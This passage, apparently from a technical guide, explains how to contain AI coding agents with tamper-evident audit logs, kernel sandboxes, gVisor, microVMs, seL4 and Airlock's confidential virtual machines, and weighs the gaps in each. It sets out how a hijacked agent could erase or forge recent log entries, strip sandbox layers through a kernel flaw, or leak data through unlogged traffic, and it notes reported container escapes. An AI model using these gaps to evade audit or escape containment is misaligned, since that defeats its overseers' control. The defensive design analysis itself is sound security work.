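An entry takes time to reach protected storage. This delay hardly matters while the agent has only its own limited rights, because the agent can't change or delete an entry in the supervisor's memory or the kernel's. It does matter if the agent, or somebody using it, gains control of the kernel. If an entry takes at most *d* seconds to reach protected storage, entries made more than *d* seconds before the takeover will survive. The intruder may be able to delete later entries, which are the ones that would show how the takeover happened.

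Storage is too slow for a supervisor to hold up each action until its log entry is safely stored. Ahmad and colleagues found that a fast internal connection could handle 54,000 messages a second and a USB connection 12,000, using messages of 512 bytes, about the size of an entry. A modern computer can produce hundreds of thousands of entries a second. Sending entries in large batches is up to 78 times as fast, but each entry then has to wait for its batch.

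HardLog treats events differently according to how dangerous they are. Starting a program or changing a process's privileges is a critical event. The kernel holds it up until the device has received its entry, along with all the earlier ones still in memory. Other events, such as reading a file, go ahead at once, and their entries follow within a guaranteed time:

*d* = 2*t<sub>b</sub>* + *c*

Here *t<sub>b</sub>* is the longest that sending a full batch can take, and *c* is the longest that HardLog may have to wait for other work. The factor of 2 is needed because an entry may arrive just after a batch has left, so it waits for that batch to finish and then for its own. In the prototype, *d* was 15 ms, and programs ran 6.3% slower on average.

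Gandhi and colleagues object that 15 ms is too long, because even a simple attack on their test machine needed only about 5 ms to tamper with the log. Their own system, OmniLog, makes every system call wait until its log entry is protected. This is practical because the call doesn't wait for a disk or a network. The kernel passes the entry to a more privileged layer of software, which copies it into memory that the kernel can't change, and the call then proceeds. The entries are written to disk later. If the kernel tries to turn off or restart the machine before then, the privileged layer intercepts the request and saves them.

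Much of OmniLog's speed comes from smaller log entries. It stores raw values instead of readable text and leaves out whatever a program can reconstruct later. In one test, its entries averaged 68 bytes, compared with 348 for the standard Linux audit program. Each processor core also has its own pair of buffers, so the cores don't wait for each other, and one buffer can fill while the other empties.

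On the faster of the two test machines, OmniLog took about 5,300 processor cycles, or roughly a microsecond, to create and protect an entry. Across eight ordinary programs, the average slowdown was 3.6% on that machine and 3.2% on the other. The standard audit program, set to record the same calls, slowed them by nearly 30%. The database SQLite slowed the most under OmniLog because it makes over half a million system calls a second on each core.

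Gandhi and colleagues didn't run OmniLog and HardLog side by side, although these figures seem to make OmniLog both safer and faster. They compared OmniLog with a version of the Linux audit program that discards its entries, and argued that HardLog would be slower than that version. The argument is plausible, but the 6.3% and 3.6% figures come from different machines with different recording rules. They also assume that the privileged layer has no serious bugs, and their prototypes didn't yet let an administrator retrieve the log.

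WinSeal reduces the delay on an ordinary Linux system without special hardware or changes to the kernel's code. In Mishra and Sekar's tests, it usually got entries out of the computer within 0.7 to 5 ms, and always within 10 ms. This delay is shorter than HardLog's limit but still leaves a gap, so WinSeal can also add tags. In benchmarks chosen for their heavy use of system calls, the complete WinSeal system slowed programs by 9.5% without tags and 15% with them.

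Another drawback of recording an action beforehand is that the entry can't include the result. It can show that the agent asked to delete a file, and perhaps that the supervisor agreed, but not whether the deletion succeeded. To record that, the recorder has to write a second entry afterwards, which may be missing if something went wrong in between.

### Airlock's agent ledger

Airlock combines most of these measures in a log designed for agents. Its recorder, the agent ledger, runs beside the supervisor in a virtual machine separate from the agent's. It keeps four kinds of record:

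1. each policy that the supervisor loads, with its hash, so that a reader can match every decision to the rules in force at the time
2. decisions about files, whether Airlock allowed or refused the request
3. each new connection that the agent's sandbox opens, with its destination
4. each connection and each look-up of a host name that leaves the supervisor's virtual machine

The last two overlap on purpose. One shows what the agent asked for and the other shows what left the device, so a difference between them would be a warning. There are too many file requests to record each one, so the ledger combines the reads and writes of an open file into one record. It still records every creation, renaming and deletion.

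The ledger chains its records and groups them into batches. For each batch, it sends an entry to Azure Confidential Ledger, Microsoft's append-only ledger service, and keeps the signed receipt. The entry contains a hash that covers the whole batch, the latest hash in the chain, and as many of the records as fit into 8 KiB. If an intruder later deletes the local log, Dana can still read many of the records and count the ones that didn't fit. When the agent is idle, the ledger still writes a record every ten seconds, so that an idle agent isn't mistaken for a stopped recorder.

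A new HTTPS connection has to wait until Azure's ledger has stored its record, because data sent over it can't be taken back. Airlock serves file requests immediately and sends their records with the next batch, every two seconds by default. This is sensible, since the files stay on a disk that Airlock controls.

By the same reasoning, plain HTTP requests and host-name look-ups should also wait, because both can carry information out. Airlock instead records them as they leave, without delaying them. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder who took over the supervisor's virtual machine could suppress the last few seconds of records for this traffic and for file requests. Dana could close part of this gap by forbidding unencrypted HTTP in the network policy, since few tasks need it.

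Abdollahi and colleagues measured the delay on 12 tasks, running each one six times. The wait added an average of 259 ms to each new HTTPS connection, most of it spent waiting for Azure to respond. A task opened 14.6 such connections on average, mainly to reach the language model, for a total wait of 3.8 seconds. Recording file requests took only 0.07 seconds per task on average, and 0.16 seconds in a run with 236,000 requests.

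With the ledger on, the mean time for a task rose from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds, or about 4%. This 3.6-second increase is close to the 3.8 seconds of measured waiting, which makes it more believable, though a difference this small could easily be chance because an agent doesn't take the same steps each time. However, the tests ran on a development board that imitates the intended hardware in software, and a user farther from Azure's servers would presumably wait longer.

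An agent spends most of its time waiting for the model, so a delay of a quarter of a second per connection is tolerable. The same delay on every file request would be too slow, because at 259 ms each, the 236,000 requests in that one run would have taken about 17 hours.

### What an intact log cannot show

Even if every tag and hash in Dana's log is correct, and the log shows that the agent read a configuration file and then contacted the new website, she still doesn't know why it did so. The agent may have needed a setting from the file to do its job, or it may have followed a planted instruction and sent the file away. Abdollahi and colleagues say that their records don't establish the intent behind permitted actions. Dana could also save the model's explanations, but a log can only prove that the model produced that text, not that the text is true.

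The log also omits activity the recorder doesn't monitor. Airlock's ledger records where a connection went but not what the agent sent over it, and it doesn't record incoming traffic. A recorder attached to Claude Code's sandbox would miss the tools that run outside the sandbox.

An audit log can miss an event that the recorder could have captured, because the audit rules exclude it. Gandhi and colleagues collected 164 published demonstrations of attacks on the Linux kernel and checked which of their system calls seven widely used sets of audit rules would have recorded. The best set recorded 15.4% of the calls in an average attack, and five of the seven recorded nothing for over 40% of the attacks. The collection is small, and the calls were identified by reading the code rather than running it. Still, a log kept under those rules could be intact and contain no trace of the attack. This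 is the other reason OmniLog records every system call.

Finally, entries made after someone else takes control of the recorder are poor evidence. Gandhi and colleagues call everything recorded after the kernel's takeover worthless, and Ahmad and colleagues also ignore such entries. But the log doesn't show Dana when the takeover happened. An intruder who holds the current key can continue the chain with plausible entries about an agent running tests, and they will all pass her checks. She has to work out the time of the takeover from other evidence to decide how much of the log to believe.

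## When the kernel itself may fail

The Landlock rule on `/etc`, the root-owned policy file and the audit log protect Dana only while the kernel on her machine works correctly. The main objection to this approach is that the kernel will eventually fail.

The part of Linux that Dana's laptop uses includes file systems, network protocols and support for dozens of devices, far more code than Anderson thought anyone could analyse. Nearly all of this code runs in kernel mode and shares the same memory. A mistake in the code for an obscure network protocol can therefore damage the kernel's records of each process's user ID and Landlock rules.

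The agent can't work without the kernel. Whenever a test opens a file or starts a program, the kernel processes values the agent may have chosen. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, most kernels are written in C, which suits work with hardware but often leads to security problems. Flaws that a program can reach through ordinary system calls are easy to repair once found, but they are also the kind attackers use most.

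A single kernel flaw can be enough to defeat a sandbox. Adding a Landlock layer can never expand what a process may do, provided the kernel applies the rules correctly. But if a process could change the kernel's record of its restrictions, it could remove all its layers at once. The file permissions on the supervisor's settings and log would also stop protecting them, because the same kernel enforces those permissions.

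The gVisor project describes a program confined only by the kernel's own features as "only one system call away from host compromise". This exaggerates a little, because the call must get past any filters and reach an unpatched flaw. Still, Abdollahi and colleagues report that agents have already escaped from both containers and virtual machines.

Developers of kernel-based sandboxes acknowledge this risk. Zed's *Sandboxing*, a guide to the agent in the Zed code editor, warns that the agent's sandbox relies on operating-system features that may contain bugs. Zed designed the sandbox to withstand a determined attacker, but doesn't promise that protection for projects on a Windows drive that the agent reaches through WSL. There the sandbox depends on how Windows and Linux identify the same file. Zed found no way to exploit this dependence in its tests, but also no documentation guaranteeing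 that the behaviour won't change.

### Layers that fail together

An obvious response is to add a second layer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Landlock and a separate user account for the agent each fail to contain one attack in ten. Out of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past Landlock. If the two layers fail for unrelated reasons, the account stops 90 of those, so 10 attacks, or one in a hundred, get past both.

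But both layers rely on the same kernel. Suppose 80 of the 100 attacks that get past Landlock use a flaw in the kernel, while the other 20 succeed because Dana made a mistake in her rules. Those 80 also get past the user account. Among the other 920 attacks, each layer fails 20 times independently of the other, so both fail together less than once on average. In total, about 80 of the 1,000 attacks, or one in twelve, get past both layers.

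More generally, let *k* be the chance that an attack defeats the kernel, and *q* the chance that a layer fails for its own reasons when the kernel holds. If those other failures are independent, the chance that *n* layers all fail is

*P<sub>n</sub>* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*q<sup>n</sup>*

Each new layer shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. If *k* is 8%, a sandbox with a hundred layers on this kernel would still fail 8% of the time, much as a hundred watchdogs running under Dana's user ID were no better than one.

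The second layer is still useful because it catches nearly all failures caused by mistakes in the rules. If Dana mistakenly lists a directory in the Landlock rules, the agent's separate account may still lack permission to write there.

Layers with no code in common can also fail together if the same attackers are good at defeating both. Suppose half the attackers can't defeat either layer, and the other half defeat each layer one time in five. Each layer then fails one time in ten overall. But a skilled attacker defeats both layers one time in 25, so together they fail one time in 50, twice as often as the one in 100 we would get by multiplying their overall failure rates. This matters for agents because a model that is good at finding flaws in one program is probably good at finding them in another.

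OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three nested barriers around models in training. Sandboxes limit the model's privileges, virtual machines separate it from the underlying computer, and network perimeters cut the cluster off from the internet. These barriers probably share less than Landlock and a user account, which both depend on the same kernel. OpenAI also tests the barriers against skilled attackers by having its strongest models try to get out, although, as Anderson argued about tiger teams, a failed attempt doesn't prove the system is secure. For highly capable models, OpenAI monitors what they do as well as sandboxing them.

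### What each reply leaves to trust

To reduce *k*, a designer has to let the agent reach less of the host's kernel, use a kernel with fewer flaws, or have something else separate the agent from Dana's files. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) classifies sandboxes by where the boundary lies: in a kernel the agent shares with the host, as with Landlock, bubblewrap and Seatbelt; in a language's runtime, as with WebAssembly; or in a virtual machine, where the agent has its own kernel. The built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Grok Build don't give the agent its own kernel.

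The table compares five replies to the objection. gVisor is hard to classify here because it acts as a kernel for the agent but runs as an ordinary process on the host's kernel.

| Reply | What the agent deals with directly | Software left in the TCB | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer system calls | The host's kernel, through the permitted calls | The whole host kernel | Programs that need a blocked call fail |
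| gVisor | A second kernel written in Go | gVisor and the host's kernel | Some Linux features are missing |
| MicroVM | Its own Linux kernel and a few virtual devices | The hypervisor, the virtual devices and the host's kernel | More memory and more setting up |
| seL4 | A small kernel with a proof, or Linux running on top of it | seL4 and the programs that handle files and network traffic | Little existing software runs on it directly |
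| Separate machine | Another computer's kernel | Whatever on Dana's machine accepts data from the other one | Files and access have to move between machines |

Filtering system calls leaves the whole kernel in the trusted computing base (TCB), because the code for permitted calls runs in the same memory as the rest of the kernel. But it keeps the agent from reaching many kernel flaws. A company that runs one fixed service can write a tight filter for it, but Dana's test suite may start almost any program, and a filter that suits most programs has to permit most calls.

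gVisor puts a second kernel between the agent and the host. Its main component, the Sentry, reimplements Linux's system calls in Go, which prevents most of the memory errors common in C. When a test asks for its process ID, the Sentry looks up the answer in its own table without calling the host's kernel. Other requests, such as reading a file, may need the host's help, but then the Sentry makes a call of its own and never passes the agent's call through. A filter restricts the calls that the Sentry can make. Depending on the settings, it can't open files itself and has to get them from a helper process.

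gVisor says that an attacker would have to defeat both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code. Separate code makes an identical flaw unlikely, so this pair should come much closer to the one-in-a-hundred case than Landlock and a user account do. But both kernels run on the same processor, and gVisor relies on the host to defend against hardware flaws. It also can't help if a fault in the software that starts containers leaves gVisor out altogether.

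An agent that takes over the kernel in its own virtual machine controls that virtual machine but not the host. To reach Dana's other files, it would also have to get past the hypervisor or the software that imitates a disk and a network card. A microVM is a virtual machine with a minimal kernel and few devices, so it starts faster and exposes less to attack. According to Prasakis, Amazon's cloud service uses microVMs to run customers' code.

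gVisor calls virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation, but its security guide also warns that virtualisation hardware doesn't by itself make a system safer. Code in the host's kernel that imitates a device can be more complex than a simple system call, and the program that manages the virtual machine often has no sandbox around it. gVisor competes with virtual machines, so it has a reason to make this point. It's still a fair one, because the strength of the boundary depends on how much the host exposes.

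Convenience tends to increase that exposure. SideKernel, a microVM for Macs that Prasakis built to be easy to use with Claude Code, lets the agent write to the directory where the user started it. If a program in the microVM opens a network port, SideKernel automatically makes it available on the Mac. Prasakis accepts the risk that a malicious agent could offer a harmful service this way. However, a proxy outside the microVM normally keeps the user's Claude credentials away from the agent. SideKernel hasn't had a formal security review, and Prasakis leaves open whether a microVM is safer than Seatbelt, because that depends on the kind of attack.

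### A kernel with a proof

seL4 takes the opposite approach. It keeps the kernel as the boundary but makes it small enough to verify. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 or so lines of C do what a formal specification requires. Later proofs showed that the specified kernel, if configured correctly, stops one component from changing or reading another's data without permission.

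seL4 is small because it leaves file systems, network protocols and most device drivers to ordinary processes. A mistake in the code for an obscure network protocol would then affect the process that contains it, not the kernel. Of the kernels discussed here, seL4 comes closest to meeting Anderson's third condition, that somebody can analyse the whole check.

The original proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, about 600 lines of assembly code and the hardware all worked correctly. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors by proving that the executable matched the C source. Wheeler's test with two compilers addresses the same worry differently. The proofs apply only to particular configurations of the kernel, and they don't rule out leaks through timing.

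For Dana, the bigger problem is that her test suite expects Linux. She would have to run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4, with other programs providing its files and network connections. Those programs have no such proof, and a flaw in the one that serves files could expose her SSH key even if seL4 worked correctly.

### A separate machine

Dana could also give the agent a spare computer. A kernel flaw there would expose only what was on that computer and what it could reach over the network. Her laptop's security would still depend on its own network code, and she would still have to be careful with any build scripts she copied back.

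Another option is to run the guard, rather than the agent, on separate hardware. NVIDIA sells a monitoring service called DOCA Argus that runs on its own processor and reads parts of the main computer's memory directly. NVIDIA says the service operates independently of the computer it protects. If so, a corrupted kernel couldn't simply stop Argus as it could stop another process. Argus looks for signs of an attack in memory. This can reveal that the kernel has failed, but it doesn't check each request before it takes effect.

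### How many developers run a sandbox

Prasakis surveyed 80 people online, of whom 68 used AI coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38%) were using an isolation environment for their agents, 7 had stopped using one, and 35 had never used one. Among the 35, 21 had never considered it, and 9 said the benefit didn't seem worth the effort. (They could give more than one reason.)

Prasakis acknowledges that these figures are only a rough guide. He recruited through his own professional network, a startup community and Georgia Tech groups, and a third of the agent users worked in security, so the true share is probably lower. But 7 of the 35 who had "never" used a sandbox said their agent's built-in one was sufficient. If all seven had it switched on, 33 of the 68, or 49%, were using some kind of sandbox.

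Many developers seem to run agents with all their own permissions. For them, turning on any working sandbox would probably reduce the risk more than replacing Landlock with a microVM would for someone who already uses a sandbox. Among people who had tried a sandbox, the most common difficulties were setting it up from scratch and getting the network to work, with eight mentions each out of 33. Only 2 of the 26 current users had a separate machine for their agents.

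### Airlock's two virtual machines

An ordinary virtual machine (VM) protects the host from the agent, but the host can still read and change everything inside it. Airlock, the system by Abdollahi and colleagues, uses two confidential VMs, whose memory the processor protects even from the host's operating system. One contains the agent, with its tools and its own Linux kernel, and the other, called the Airlock VM, contains the supervisor.

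The design uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture. The host still provides memory and decides when each virtual machine runs, but a small piece of trusted firmware controls which memory each one can use. The agent's virtual machine has no disk or network connection that it can use by itself, so all its requests for files and network connections go through the Airlock VM:

1. Each virtual machine gives the firmware a policy that identifies the other by a hash of its initial state. The firmware checks that the two policies agree and that the hashes match its own measurements.
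2. The firmware sets aside some memory that only these two virtual machines can use. It also removes any memory that the agent's virtual machine shares with the host. Nobody can change the policies after this.
3. A program in the Airlock VM called the compute driver asks a small program in the agent's virtual machine to start a container, and then starts the supervisor. On the supervisor's request, a process in the container called the broker starts the agent with a seccomp filter and Landlock rules, as in OpenShell, on which Airlock builds.
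4. When the agent opens a file, the kernel in its virtual machine puts a request into the shared memory. A policy engine in the Airlock VM checks the path, and another component reads or writes the disk if the policy allows it.
5. When the agent opens a network connection, the broker forwards the request to the supervisor. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request, then makes the connection itself.

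The agent gets only fake credentials. The supervisor replaces them with the real ones in requests to approved services, so even an agent that found another way onto the network wouldn't have Dana's keys. The Airlock VM also keeps the agent ledger, which records these requests.

Suppose Dana's agent takes over the kernel in its own virtual machine. The Landlock rules there no longer restrain it, but it still has to request every file from the Airlock VM, which serves files from only one directory on its disk. If Dana's SSH key isn't in that directory, the agent can't get it. The agent also can't contact an unapproved site, because the supervisor makes all the connections.

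The protection is coarser after the takeover, though. Airlock's file rules can differ between users in the agent's virtual machine, but that machine's kernel supplies the user ID in each request. Lampson wanted the system to attach the sender's name so that senders couldn't forge it, and here the agent controls the kernel that attaches it. The Airlock VM can reliably identify which virtual machine sent a request, but not which user. Dana should therefore assume that a compromised agent has the widest file access the policy gives any user in that virtual machine.

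### What Airlock trusts

Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent may be hostile from the start and may gain full control of its virtual machine. They also assume that the host's operating system and hypervisor may be hostile and cooperate with the agent. These assumptions are much harsher than Sandlock's, which exclude flaws in the host's kernel.

That leaves the processor, its firmware, everything in the Airlock VM and the user who chooses the rules as the trusted parts.

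These guarantees don't cover several dangers. The host can prevent either virtual machine from running, and an agent can misuse a service that the policy allows. Someone with physical access to the hardware could attack it directly. Airlock reduces but doesn't eliminate the ways the agent could pass information to a hostile host. Files on disk need separate protection, because a hostile host could otherwise alter them or restore an old version. Abdollahi and colleagues have built a prototype that adds this protection.

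Abdollahi and colleagues based their security analysis on Airlock's design and did not try to break the system. The analysis also relies on a processor with Arm's confidential computing features, which they couldn't buy, so they used a software emulator to check that Airlock worked and a development board to measure its speed. The board lacks the hardware memory checks on which the isolation depends, so the measurements give a rough estimate of Airlock's performance overhead but don't test how well it contains an agent.

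### What Airlock costs

Abdollahi and colleagues gave an OpenClaw agent 12 tasks and ran each one six times with Airlock and six times with ordinary OpenShell in a single virtual machine. The table shows the mean time per task without the agent ledger.

| Part of the task | OpenShell alone | With Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the language model | 65.9 s | 65.2 s |
| Remote tools, such as web search | 4.3 s | 5.5 s |
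| Local commands, files and other processing | 15.5 s | 20.7 s |
| Whole task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s |

Local work took 33% longer in the Airlock runs, but the whole task took only 7% longer because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Part of the extra local time came from the agent taking slightly more steps in those runs. Local work took 28% longer per step.

Chance clearly affected the results. With Airlock, the local work in the four tasks that mainly used the disk took 8% longer, but the tasks finished 4% faster because the agent happened to need fewer steps. Abdollahi and colleagues didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct, so the comparison covers only speed.

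The comparison also gave both setups the same total resources, so Airlock's supervisor left less for the agent. OpenShell alone had three virtual processors and 3 GB of memory. With Airlock, the agent's virtual machine had two processors and 2 GB, and the Airlock VM had the remaining processor and 1 GB. That is fair for a laptop, where the supervisor and the agent have to share the hardware, but some of the slowdown may come from the agent's smaller share rather than from the messages between the virtual machines.

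In separate tests of those messages, sending large amounts of data through Airlock's sockets was 51–70% slower than between two processes in one virtual machine, though a short message and its reply took slightly less time. File operations slowed by at most 14%, except small writes that had to reach the disk before the program could continue, which took 2.5 times as long. Dana might notice the slower writes with a database, but probably not with a test suite that mostly reads source files.

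Abdollahi and colleagues expect lower overhead on real hardware, mainly because future processors could deliver signals from the disk and network card without involving the host. They haven't built Airlock for Intel or AMD processors, and say that doing so would need the manufacturers' cooperation.

### The same reasoning one level down

Airlock shows that something other than an operating system's kernel can contain an agent, so the host's operating system doesn't have to be the root of trust. If the firmware and the processor work as intended, a flaw in the host's kernel doesn't give the agent access to Dana's files.

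But the reasons for trusting the firmware are the same as for trusting a kernel. The agent can't write to the firmware, so it can't change the rules about memory. The firmware works out for itself which virtual machine is making a request, just as the kernel looks up a process's user ID in its own tables. A virtual machine can only make requests of the firmware, which can cut off that machine's access to memory. Airlock therefore applies the argument for kernel-based sandboxes one level down. The component at the bottom is smaller and the agent has fewer ways to reach it, which are two of the properties of a good stopping point.

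The trusted part also still includes a kernel. In the prototype, the Airlock VM runs Linux 6.12, the same version as the agent's virtual machine and the host. The agent can't make system calls to the Airlock VM's kernel, so it couldn't use most of the flaws there that it could use against its own kernel. But that kernel still handles some data from the agent. By default, a part of it called vhost processes the agent's network messages, because this was faster than using an ordinary program. The gVisor project cites vhost as an example of code that can be more complex than a simple system call and carries the same risks.

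Airlock can also process these messages in an ordinary program, which seems the better choice if containment matters more than speed. A flaw in the program would still be serious, but the kernel could limit what the program could do. Using a different kernel in the Airlock VM would also make one flaw less likely to affect both virtual machines, although somebody would have to adapt the supervisor to the new kernel.

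Abdollahi and colleagues suggest moving the policy checks onto a separate data processor, the kind of hardware that runs NVIDIA's monitor. The supervisor would then share neither a kernel nor a main processor with the agent. The data processor would still need trusted software of its own, and the design would have to ensure that the agent's virtual machine had no other way out.
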